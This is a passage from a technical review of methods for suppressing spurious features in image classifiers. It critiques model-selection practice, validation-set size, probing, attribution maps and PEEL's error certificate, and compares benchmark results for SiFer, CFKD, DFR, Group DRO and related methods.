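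Tiwari and Shenoy stress that they use no knowledge of which features are spurious. This is true of training but only partly of tuning. For CelebA, they chose the settings by unbiased accuracy, which requires knowing the gender of the person in each validation image. NICO's validation set includes the three contexts missing from training. For ImageNet-9, they appear to report accuracy on the same images they used for tuning. The fairest tests of the claim are BAR with training images for validation, and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that they did not use for tuning.

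*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats selection by worst-group accuracy as "oracle" selection, meaning that it uses information the user is not supposed to have, at least for methods that claim to need no group labels. By that standard, the usual results for JTT and Learning from Failure are oracle results too.

### Model selection as part of the method

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Choosing them also requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, so the paper considers a method incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

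They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. They hid one domain at a time for testing, trained each method with 20 random settings and picked the best model in three ways:

- **Training-domain validation** uses held-out images from all the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one of the training domains and measures accuracy on the one left out. It averages the result over every choice of omitted domain, then retrains with the best settings on all of them.
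- **Test-domain validation**, the oracle, uses images from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one measurement per setting, at the end of training, and do not regard this as a valid way to compare methods.

They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the results for ERM and for IRM, which looks for a classifier that is optimal in every environment.

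| Selection method | Coloured digits: ERM | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Under each of the three selection methods, no training method beat ERM by more than one point on average. With training-domain validation, IRM was no better than ERM on the coloured digits, but with the oracle it was almost 12 points better. A paper that reported only the oracle result would make IRM look much more effective.

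The relation between image and label changes across domains in only one of the seven datasets, the coloured digits. In the other six, mainly the appearance of the images changes, and switching from training-domain validation to the oracle changed IRM's accuracy by at most three points. Model selection therefore seems to matter most when a spurious correlation changes, which is the case suppression is meant for.

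Later work supports this. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes training runs in which checkpoints with high validation accuracy did badly in the test domain, and attributes much of the problem to the spurious correlation in the validation set. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that oracle selection gives an advantage to methods with more settings, because they offer more ways to fit the test data, so part of SiFer's lead over ERM in the first column of the BAR table should be discounted. No replacement is generally accepted. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* uses training-domain validation to avoid leaking test information, but questions whether it is the best approach.

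### Validation sets with almost no conflicting examples

Delzer and Bender found that, even with group labels, selecting settings by average or worst-group accuracy can fail when the validation set has too few conflicting examples. In half of their artificially biased datasets, the validation set had 98 images from each of two majority groups and two from each of two minority groups.

One of these datasets contains tissue images from two hospitals, and the spurious feature is a difference in colour between the two hospitals' images. An ERM network made two errors on the validation set, for an accuracy of 99.0%. On a test set with balanced groups, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst group.

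Measuring validation accuracy by group would have given a warning, because both validation errors were in the same minority group. But validation accuracy on the other minority group would still have been 100%, while test accuracy on that group was only about 12%, assuming the network classified nearly all the majority images in the test set correctly.

With two images per group, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Trying many settings makes it more likely that one scores well by chance. Suppose a model classifies 30% of conflicting images correctly. It has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of getting all four minority images right. Among 100 such models with independent errors, there is a 56% chance that at least one does so, and tuning would select that model.

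Delzer and Bender had this problem with P-ClArC, which projects out the direction of the spurious feature (the concept vector) at a chosen layer. On one version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest with the projection at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On the ovarian follicles, the selected model had an average group accuracy of 76.6%. Another model, which differed only in how they calculated the concept vector, would have reached 81.1%.

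Errors in the group labels added to the problem. On the smiling task with SpRAy labels, the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation accuracy varied widely in test accuracy, and their validation scores did not indicate which would do well on the test set. One of the 20 was about as accurate as the best model tuned with true labels, so training had produced a good model but validation accuracy had failed to identify it. Delzer and Bender think Group DRO gave steadier results partly because it has fewer settings, so the search had fewer chances to find a model that scored well on validation by luck.

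Ten examples per group are better than two but still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model classifies 8 of 10 correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 12.6 percentage points, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. A competing model with 6 correct could easily be just as good. Even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy of 69%. With 80 correct out of 100, the interval narrows to 71–87%, and at the same accuracy, narrowing it to five points either side takes about 250 examples.

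Counterfactual images offer a way to select models without group labels. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, an image generator changes each image slightly until the model's prediction flips. A teacher, either a human expert or a model trained on balanced data, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. Feedback accuracy is the share of images for which the teacher judges that it has. If the generator can flip predictions from "not smiling" to "smiling" just by darkening a watermark, the teacher will judge that the correct label has not changed, and feedback accuracy will be low. The measure depends on the quality of the generated images, but Delzer and Bender could not judge that quality for the tissue images without expert knowledge.

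### Randomising the feature

Once the settings are fixed, the first check is the randomisation test, on test images that played no part in tuning:

1. Randomise the feature and leave the rest of each image alone.
2. Record the change in accuracy, the share of predictions that change, and the average change in the logit margin.
3. Repeat the measurements with a null edit of the same kind to guard against false alarms, as in PEEL.

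Accuracy alone can hide a feature's effect on predictions. If randomising the background makes 30 correct predictions wrong and 30 wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same even though 60 predictions changed. Counting changed predictions can also miss a shortcut when other shortcuts outweigh it, as happened in Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts. The logit margin is more sensitive. In Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts, a measure based on this margin averaged 0.10 for shortcuts that training had covered and 5.27 for those it had not.

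If the edit leaves the core feature intact, a clear change in the output shows that the model uses the spurious feature. If the output changes about as much as it does under the null edit, the model hardly uses the feature on these images, but it may not have learned the core feature instead, as SiFer's low accuracy on the CIFAR-MNIST objects illustrates. The check is also impossible for features that nobody can edit cleanly, such as gender in a portrait.

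### Measuring accuracy by group

Group accuracy requires only group labels for the test set and no editing, so it can cover gender. It measures how often the model is wrong on the images where the shortcut fails, which is what most users care about.

Worst-group accuracy is less informative about the cause of errors. A group can have low accuracy because its images are difficult, its labels are unreliable or its class is rare. A rise in worst-group accuracy can also have several causes. Part of JTT's gain on Waterbirds, for example, came from balancing the classes. If randomising the spurious feature has little effect but one group still has much lower accuracy than the others, the cause is probably something else, perhaps a second shortcut.

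Reporting accuracy for every group is useful because the average can rise while one group gets worse. On a version of the hair-colour task, Delzer and Bender found that deep feature reweighting raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. The smallest group in that test set has 165 images. If that was the worst group, the drop is four images and could easily be chance. Each binary shortcut also doubles the number of groups, so two classes and four shortcuts give 32 groups, some of which may be almost empty.

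### Probing each layer

Probes help show where in the network the feature survives, but their accuracies need to be compared with those of probes on an ERM network and with a constant guess. In CelebA's training set, always answering "not blond" is right 85% of the time, while always answering "woman" is right 58% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore be no better than a constant guess for hair colour, but much better than one for gender.

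A feature may still be present when a probe fails to detect it. In the LEACE example, a unit is 0 when the feature is absent and +1 or −1 when it is present. A linear probe would miss this feature, although a later layer could recover it. A probe can also fail because it was trained on too few examples, or because a penalty on large weights made it miss a faint feature.

A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the feature, because the later layers may ignore it. For example, the later layers of an ERM network trained on CIFAR-MNIST ignore the object.

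The probe may not be detecting the intended feature. On the Waterbirds training set, a probe for the background could be right 95% of the time by using only the bird. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe is likely to use other features even if the intended feature alone would allow perfect accuracy. Methods that erase whatever a probe or adversary uses can therefore damage the core feature and leave part of the spurious one behind.

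Training and testing the probe on balanced groups reduces the problem, since a probe that used only the bird would then be right only half the time. Tiwari and Shenoy fitted their CelebA probes to validation images in which hair colour and gender were still correlated, so part of the change they measured in one feature may reflect the other.

### Inspecting attribution maps

Attribution maps come last because they are the hardest to interpret, but they can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. They work best when the spurious feature occupies its own region of the image. For example, in portraits with an added watermark, Delzer and Bender's heatmaps showed that some predictions of "smiling" depended on the watermark rather than the mouth.

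A few convincing maps are weak evidence that the feature was suppressed, because some images don't contain it, and the model may classify those for valid reasons while relying on the shortcut on others. Maps also cannot separate features that occupy the same pixels. If the highlighted region is a patch of tissue, the model may be using the shape of the cells or the colour of the stain. A suspicion raised by a map should therefore be tested with the first check, since randomising the feature can confirm it or rule it out.

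### PEEL's certificate

The checks so far produce separate measurements. Alavi's PEEL procedure combines some of them into a certificate, an upper bound on the model's error rate on edited data. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

e + c / (1 − δ).

Here e is the error rate on ordinary data, c is the share of accepted edits that change the model's prediction, and δ is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that are faulty. If there are several kinds of edit, the formula uses the largest value of c / (1 − δ).

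A valid edit leaves the correct label unchanged, so the model can be wrong on the edited image only if it was already wrong on the original or if the edit changed its prediction. The error rate on validly edited images is therefore at most e plus the rate at which valid edits change predictions. We can measure how often predictions change only across all accepted edits, some of which are faulty. In the worst case, every changed prediction came from a valid edit, so dividing the measured rate by 1 − δ, the smallest possible share of valid edits, gives an upper limit on the rate for valid edits.

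For example, with an error rate of 5%, 3% changed predictions and at most 10% faulty edits, the bound is

5% + 3% / 0.9 = 8.3%.

Sampling error raises this bound considerably. For one kind of edit and 95% confidence overall, e and c each need an allowance of √(ln 60 / 2n), where n is the number of images used to measure that quantity. With 1,000 images for each, the allowance is 4.5 percentage points and the bound rises to about 18%. With 10,000 images for each, the bound is about 11%. The 10% limit on faulty edits also has to come from an audit. A random sample of 39 accepted edits with no faults is just enough to support it.

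The certificate requires an audit without mistakes and data that was not used to train the model or choose the edits. It also assumes that the images whose edits pass validation are typical of the whole dataset. If the validator tends to reject valid edits that would change the model's prediction, c will be too low.

Even if these conditions hold, the bound doesn't cover shortcuts that the edits leave unchanged. It covers single edits and mixtures of them, but not images in which both the background and the watermark have changed. Edits that barely alter the feature also produce a low c, and therefore a low bound, but they hardly test whether the feature was suppressed. This matters in practice because most of the background edits from Alavi's image generator failed to change the type of background.

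The bound is also an average, so it does not limit the error on a group in which the shortcut always conflicts with the label. Suppose the edits give every Waterbirds image a random background, and the classes keep their training-set proportions. Waterbirds on land then make up about 12% of the edited images. If all the original errors were on waterbirds and all the changed predictions were on waterbirds placed on land, then with the figures in the example, the model could be wrong on half of the waterbirds on land.

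In Alavi's tests, the certificate held but was loose. On Waterbirds with an added watermark, it held in all 20 combinations of model and edit, with bounds of 7.8–8.9% and measured values of 1.6–1.8%. In the experiment with four shortcuts, the average bound was 40% and the average measured value was 27%.

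## How the methods compare on benchmarks

Tiwari and Shenoy tested the feature sieve on five datasets of real photographs in 2023. Later studies compared many of its alternatives under common conditions, but none of those described here included the sieve. How it ranks against them therefore has to be inferred from the 2023 scores and from later findings about the baselines used in that test.

### The datasets

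The 2023 benchmarks differ in what changes between training and testing and in how many bias-conflicting examples the training set contains. The shares in the last column come from Tiwari and Shenoy.

| Dataset | Task | What changes in the test images | Conflicting share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Recognise six human activities | Unusual backgrounds, such as climbing on ice instead of rock | 0% |
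| CelebA | Tell blond hair from other hair | Nothing, but the score weights all groups equally | 0.8% |
| NICO | Recognise ten kinds of animal | Three of the ten contexts are new | 0% |
| ImageNet-9 | Sort photographs into nine broad classes | Nothing | 0% |
| ImageNet-A | The same task, with no further training | Only photographs that ImageNet models have misclassified | 0% |

The spurious feature in ImageNet-9 is texture. Some researchers use versions of BAR in which 1% or 5% of the training images conflict with the shortcut, so BAR scores from different papers may come from different training sets. A newer comparison includes UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts.

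### SiFer's scores from 2023

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations where Tiwari and Shenoy list them.

| Method | CelebA (unbiased) | NICO | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 75.9 | 90.8 ± 0.6 | 24.9 ± 1.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 84.2 ± 0.4 | – | 86.0 | 24.6 |
| Group DRO | 85.4 ± 0.5 | 77.6 | – | – |
| LWBC | 88.9 ± 1.6 | – | 94.0 ± 0.2 | 36.0 ± 0.5 |
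| EnD | 91.2 ± 0.2 | – | – | – |
| DecAug | – | 85.2 | – | – |
| NAS-OoD | – | 88.7 | – | – |
| CaaM | – | – | 95.7 | 32.8 |
| SiFer | 89.0 ± 0.9 | 86.2 ± 0.9 | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 40.0 ± 0.8 |

LWBC uses a committee of classifiers to find conflicting examples and gives them more weight. EnD, Group DRO and DecAug need labels for the spurious feature or the context. NAS-OoD searches for a better network architecture, and CaaM learns which parts of an image to focus on by dividing the data into environments during training.

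SiFer also led on BAR, by 2.2 points when validation used test images and by 1.4 points when it used training images.

SiFer's clearest lead is on ImageNet-A, where it is 4.0 points ahead of LWBC. If each score is an average of five runs, that lead is more than nine standard errors. Its two leads on BAR are each less than two standard errors. On CelebA, SiFer is 0.1 points ahead of LWBC, with a standard error of 0.8, and 2.2 points behind EnD. On NICO, it is one point ahead of DecAug, which has no reported spread, and 2.5 points behind NAS-OoD. Tiwari and Shenoy consider the NAS-OoD comparison unfair because that method changes the architecture.

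Even SiFer's lead on ImageNet-A may be due in large part to its starting weights. SiFer started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and ImageNet-9 is a subset of ImageNet, so the network could already sort such photographs into a thousand classes. Tiwari and Shenoy don't say whether the ERM baseline started from the same weights, but its score suggests that it probably didn't. SiFer beats ERM by seven points on ImageNet-9, where the training and test distributions are the same, and erasing useful features is unlikely to produce that gain.

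In the same tables, ERM with self-supervised pretraining reached 34.2% on ImageNet-A, 9.3 points above plain ERM, while LWBC gained 11.1 points over plain ERM. On BAR, with training images used for validation, self-supervised pretraining raised ERM from 35.3% to 60.9%, and LWBC reached 62.0%. Better initial features could therefore account for most of LWBC's apparent gain in these results.

SiFer's 10.3-point lead over ERM on NICO has a similar problem, because at least some of it must come from animals in familiar contexts, and probably most of it does. According to Tiwari and Shenoy, only 10% of the test images show new contexts, so getting all of those right instead of all of them wrong would add only 10 points.

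Tiwari and Shenoy don't say which baseline scores they measured and which they copied. Only some scores have standard deviations, and the number of decimals varies within a single table, so several probably come from earlier papers with other training set-ups. At least one baseline, the runner-up on BAR when training images are used for validation, used a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18.

The Group DRO baseline on CelebA looks weak. Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for Group DRO. Unbiased accuracy is an average over groups, so theirs must have been at least 86.7%, compared with 85.4% in the table. They used a larger network, which may explain the difference.

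The comparison omits JTT and deep feature reweighting (DFR), two of the most common methods for these problems. Alavi later measured 89.9% worst-group accuracy for DFR on CelebA, which is higher than SiFer's average over all groups. SiFer's CelebA score was therefore not unusually high for the field. However, DFR used a ResNet-50 and group-labelled examples, so it may not be the better method for someone without such labels.

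### Stronger ERM baselines on BAR

SiFer improves most over ERM on BAR, by 20 points with one validation set and 30 with the other. Later papers report much better ERM results on this dataset.

*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) uses a version of the benchmark in which 1% of the training images conflict with the shortcut. It reports accuracies of 68.0% for ERM, 68.3% for Learning from Failure and 71.7% for an ensemble-based extension of Learning from Failure. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the reported averages don't all match the results for each activity. ERM's average is the mean of its six class accuracies, but the same calculation gives 66.8% for Learning from Failure and 69.5% for the extension. Learning from Failure did much better than ERM on diving (67.2% against 52.6%) and worse on throwing (40.8% against 48.4%), so its main effect may have been to move errors from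 one activity to another.

ERM did even better with 5% conflicting images. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) compares it with six methods that need no labels for the spurious feature, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. ERM scored 82.7% on one measure of accuracy and 90.9% on another, and the best method beat it by 1.7 and 0.6 points. Four of the six methods, including Learning from Failure, scored below ERM on both.

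These training sets contain a few conflicting images and SiFer's had none, so the scores are not directly comparable. But those few images are unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) also reports a higher ERM score on BAR than two earlier papers did, and argues that its method's lead therefore comes from debiasing, not from a weak baseline. SiFer's lead over a well-tuned ERM network with the same pretraining could be much smaller than 30 points.

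Some later papers that use BAR and NICO do not compare against SiFer. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023), for example, reports gains over LWBC of 2.2 points on BAR and 1.3 on NICO, and compares its method only with LWBC, Learning from Failure and ReBias.

### A comparison with very few conflicting examples

Delzer and Bender avoided unequal baselines by applying every correction to the same biased network. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM on each dataset, then corrected it with DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC or Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD).

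Four of the five image sources come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other is split 98 to 2. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images. The fifth source, the follicle images, has 1,205 training images and keeps the natural imbalance of the data.

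CFKD is a complete training method, although its counterfactual images can also help with model selection, as described earlier. Delzer and Bender trained the image generator on the same biased data and made four counterfactual versions of every training and validation image. They added a version to the dataset with its original label if the teacher judged that it still belonged to that class. They then fine-tuned the network's last layer on the enlarged dataset. CFKD can therefore produce conflicting examples for a group that is rare or missing in the training data, without anyone naming the spurious feature.

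The table shows unbiased accuracy in per cent on the test images. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
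| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
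| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC was second on average. On hair colour, where the spurious feature is gender, CFKD gained 6.4 and 11.0 points, while no other method gained more than 2.4. Concept vectors estimated from eight conflicting images may be too inaccurate for a feature as complex as gender. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD left unbiased accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR scored highest there, less than a point above P-ClArC and Group DRO.

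The ranking changes somewhat on worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the nine datasets, this was 22.3% for ERM, 35.8% for DFR, 47.9% for P-ClArC, 48.4% for Group DRO, 60.5% for RR-ClArC and 63.4% for CFKD. The gap between the top two methods shrinks from 5.1 to 2.9 points, and Group DRO catches up with P-ClArC. Delzer and Bender chose the settings of all methods except CFKD by unbiased accuracy, which may have put Group DRO at a disadvantage because it is designed to optimise worst-group performance.

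These results understate how well DFR can perform with more data. To keep the conditions equal, Delzer and Bender gave it no held-out images, so on eight of the nine datasets it refitted the last layer on 32 images already used to train the network. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 372 images, of which the network classified only 81.6% correctly before refitting, and accuracy rose by ten points.

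Delzer and Bender's second explanation for DFR's poor results on the squares is that the last layer may be the wrong place to separate two such simple features. The CFKD result contradicts this, because CFKD also changed only the last layer of the same network and raised accuracy on the symmetric squares from 51.1% to 94.5%. The final representation therefore contained the core feature, and DFR's problem was a lack of suitable examples.

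Group DRO normally replaces ERM from the start, but here it was used to correct a network that already fitted nearly all its training images. It took several hundred epochs, sometimes over a thousand, but never more than two hours. P-ClArC took one or two minutes for each setting. CFKD needed the most computation because it generates images.

CFKD's lead also depends on a very good teacher. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert, which gave CFKD indirect access to information that the other methods did not have. The teacher also has to judge up to 4,000 images, four generated versions of each of 1,000 originals. Labelling the spurious feature directly would take only 1,000 judgements, but the labeller would have to know what the feature was. A human teacher would make some mistakes, and the study did not measure their effect.

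The ranking has two further limitations. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of that method. The study also used only one biased network per dataset, so the scores have no standard deviations.

### Inferred group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps showing which parts of the input the network used. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, so the averages below exclude the four on which SpRAy failed completely.

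| Average unbiased accuracy on five datasets | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 69.6% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 85.0% |
| SpRAy labels | 65.7% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 85.0% |

CFKD uses no group labels, so its score is the same in both rows. ERM averaged 63.7% on these datasets. When the group labels came from SpRAy, DFR lost about two thirds of its advantage over ERM, and Group DRO lost the least of the methods that use group labels.

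RR-ClArC's results varied widely around its average. With SpRAy labels, its accuracy fell by 11.7 points on the symmetric smiling task and by 11.0 on the follicles, where it finished 3.7 points below the uncorrected network. P-ClArC improved on the uncorrected network on all five datasets, which makes it the safer of the two when the labels are unreliable.

RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points on the symmetric squares when it used SpRAy labels instead of the true ones. SpRAy mislabelled almost none of those images, so the gain comes mostly from chance in training and in choosing the settings. Chance could also easily explain differences of a few points between methods elsewhere in the study.

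### Supplied and generated edits

Alavi's experiment E4 compares PEEL with other methods on standard benchmarks, where conflicting examples are less scarce. Every network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained with the same optimiser and scored after its last epoch. Besides Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA, the experiment includes Spawrious, in which location is correlated with class. Its one-to-one version pairs each class with one location, and its many-to-many version pairs groups of classes with groups of locations.

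PEEL's results depend on whether the edits are supplied or generated. With supplied edits, PEEL can use the exact operations for changing the background or the nearby object in the benchmark's images. It starts from either a handwritten list or hypotheses about the model's mistakes, which a language model matches to the supplied operations. With generated edits, an image editor has to make the edits from the hypotheses. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent over three runs.

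| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 ± 1.4 | 20.0 ± 1.3 | 44.8 ± 3.0 | 55.1 ± 4.1 | 34.1 ± 2.3 |
| JTT | 80.6 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 4.6 | 49.8 ± 5.8 | 53.7 ± 4.5 | 26.6 ± 4.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 ± 1.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 87.6 ± 3.8 | **80.1 ± 3.6** | 40.2 ± 1.3 |
| DFR | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 86.9 ± 1.0 | **89.9 ± 0.1** | 71.9 ± 1.2 | 44.1 ± 1.9 |
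| ShortcutProbe | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 88.5 ± 0.4 | 82.4 ± 0.8 | 55.1 ± 4.0 | 32.7 ± 1.3 |
| PEEL, supplied edits from a list | **94.0 ± 0.4** | **94.1 ± 0.4** | – | – | – |
| PEEL, supplied edits matched to mistakes | 93.5 ± 0.3 | **94.1 ± 1.0** | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0 ± 0.5 | 72.0 ± 5.2 | 42.8 ± 5.7 | 73.2 ± 3.5 | **46.5 ± 1.6** |

With supplied edits, PEEL beat every other method on both datasets where such edits exist. Its lead over DFR was about two points on Waterbirds and seven on UrbanCars, where DFR has to balance the combinations of two shortcuts. But exact edits provide more information than group labels, so this result shows the benefit of valid edits when they are available. Perfect background swaps can produce any number of images of waterbirds on land, while Group DRO has only the 56 in the training set.

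Matching the supplied edits to the model's mistakes worked almost as well as using the handwritten list. Alavi points out that this tests whether the language model can select the right operation from a small set, not whether PEEL can invent one.

PEEL with generated edits scored 14 points lower on Waterbirds and 22 points lower on UrbanCars than PEEL with supplied edits, mainly because the editor often failed to change the background. Its UrbanCars score also ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% across runs. On CelebA, it did no better than ERM. It had the highest score only on the many-to-many version of Spawrious, where its lead over DFR was less than two standard errors.

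ShortcutProbe is a fairer comparison for PEEL with generated edits, because it needs class labels for the validation images but no group labels. It beat PEEL with generated edits by 6 to 40 points on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. On Spawrious, it did no better than ERM, while PEEL gained 18 and 12 points.

Alavi also tried replacing the hypotheses with a network that learns to propose edits, which the image-text model CLIP accepts or rejects. The network learned to paint over the object itself, and CLIP still accepted 79–92% of those edits. Worst-group accuracy never exceeded ERM's by more than the variation between runs.

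In a test on text, selecting which types of edit to use had no advantage over using them all. Alavi trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts in the same task. Accuracy was 64.7% with all 12 available types of rewriting, 62.8% when PEEL selected the types based on the model's mistakes, and 59.0% with ERM. When edits are easy to make and harmless, using all of them may be simpler than finding out which ones matter.

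Image generation seems to work better when group labels are also available. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut out the object in each training image and generated four new backgrounds for it. They first trained a network to give the same object similar representations on different backgrounds, then fine-tuned it with Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent over three runs. MetaShift and NICO++ are two more datasets in which context is correlated with class.

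| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

Only the lead on MetaShift is large enough to matter. DFR did equally well on Waterbirds and NICO++ with no generated images and much less computation. When Yadav and colleagues left out the stage that aligns representations and ran Group DRO on the generated images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, two points below the score they list for Group DRO on the original images. The generated images helped only when combined with a loss that trained the network to ignore the background.

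Baseline results also vary between papers on the same benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds, while the 2026 comparisons by Yadav and colleagues and by Alavi list 70.8% and 74.1%, all with a ResNet-50. A method that reached 85% would therefore be an improvement of 25 points over the lowest of these baselines and about 11 over the highest. The two 2026 comparisons list nearly the same accuracy for DFR, at 92.3% and 92.2%, but differ by five points on Group DRO.

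### Benchmarks on which ERM is hard to beat

On broader benchmarks, the alternatives compare less favourably with ERM. Delzer and Bender cite five such benchmarks, including *Change is Hard* and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, in which no method clearly beat ERM. They say the results are often mixed and that ERM sometimes matches or outperforms the best methods for reducing reliance on spurious features.

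This seems to contradict a table in which ERM scores 20.0% on UrbanCars and every other method scores above 70%. The kind of shift explains part of the difference. UrbanCars, Waterbirds and CelebA each have a strong correlation that fails in known groups, and the methods target that failure. Most of the datasets used by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz change the appearance of the images instead. NICO, with its new contexts, lies in between. On NICO, 4 of the 13 alternatives in Tiwari and Shenoy's table score below ERM, including domain-adversarial training (75.6%) and IRM (59.2%).

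The gap between methods also depends on the measure. On NICO++, Yadav and colleagues' method improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 12.5 points but average accuracy by only 3.1. On Waterbirds, the gains were 21.7 and 3.8 points. Methods can therefore look much closer when ranked by average accuracy, even if their accuracy on rare groups differs greatly.

On datasets with a known shortcut, ERM can also beat methods that have to infer which examples conflict with it. JTT scored below ERM on both versions of Spawrious in Alavi's experiment, by 1.4 and 7.5 points. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* reports that Learning from Failure and a related method also scored below ERM on versions of CelebA with 1% and 5% conflicting examples, with results that varied widely between runs. Group DRO and DFR, which use group labels, beat ERM on all five datasets in Alavi's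 table.
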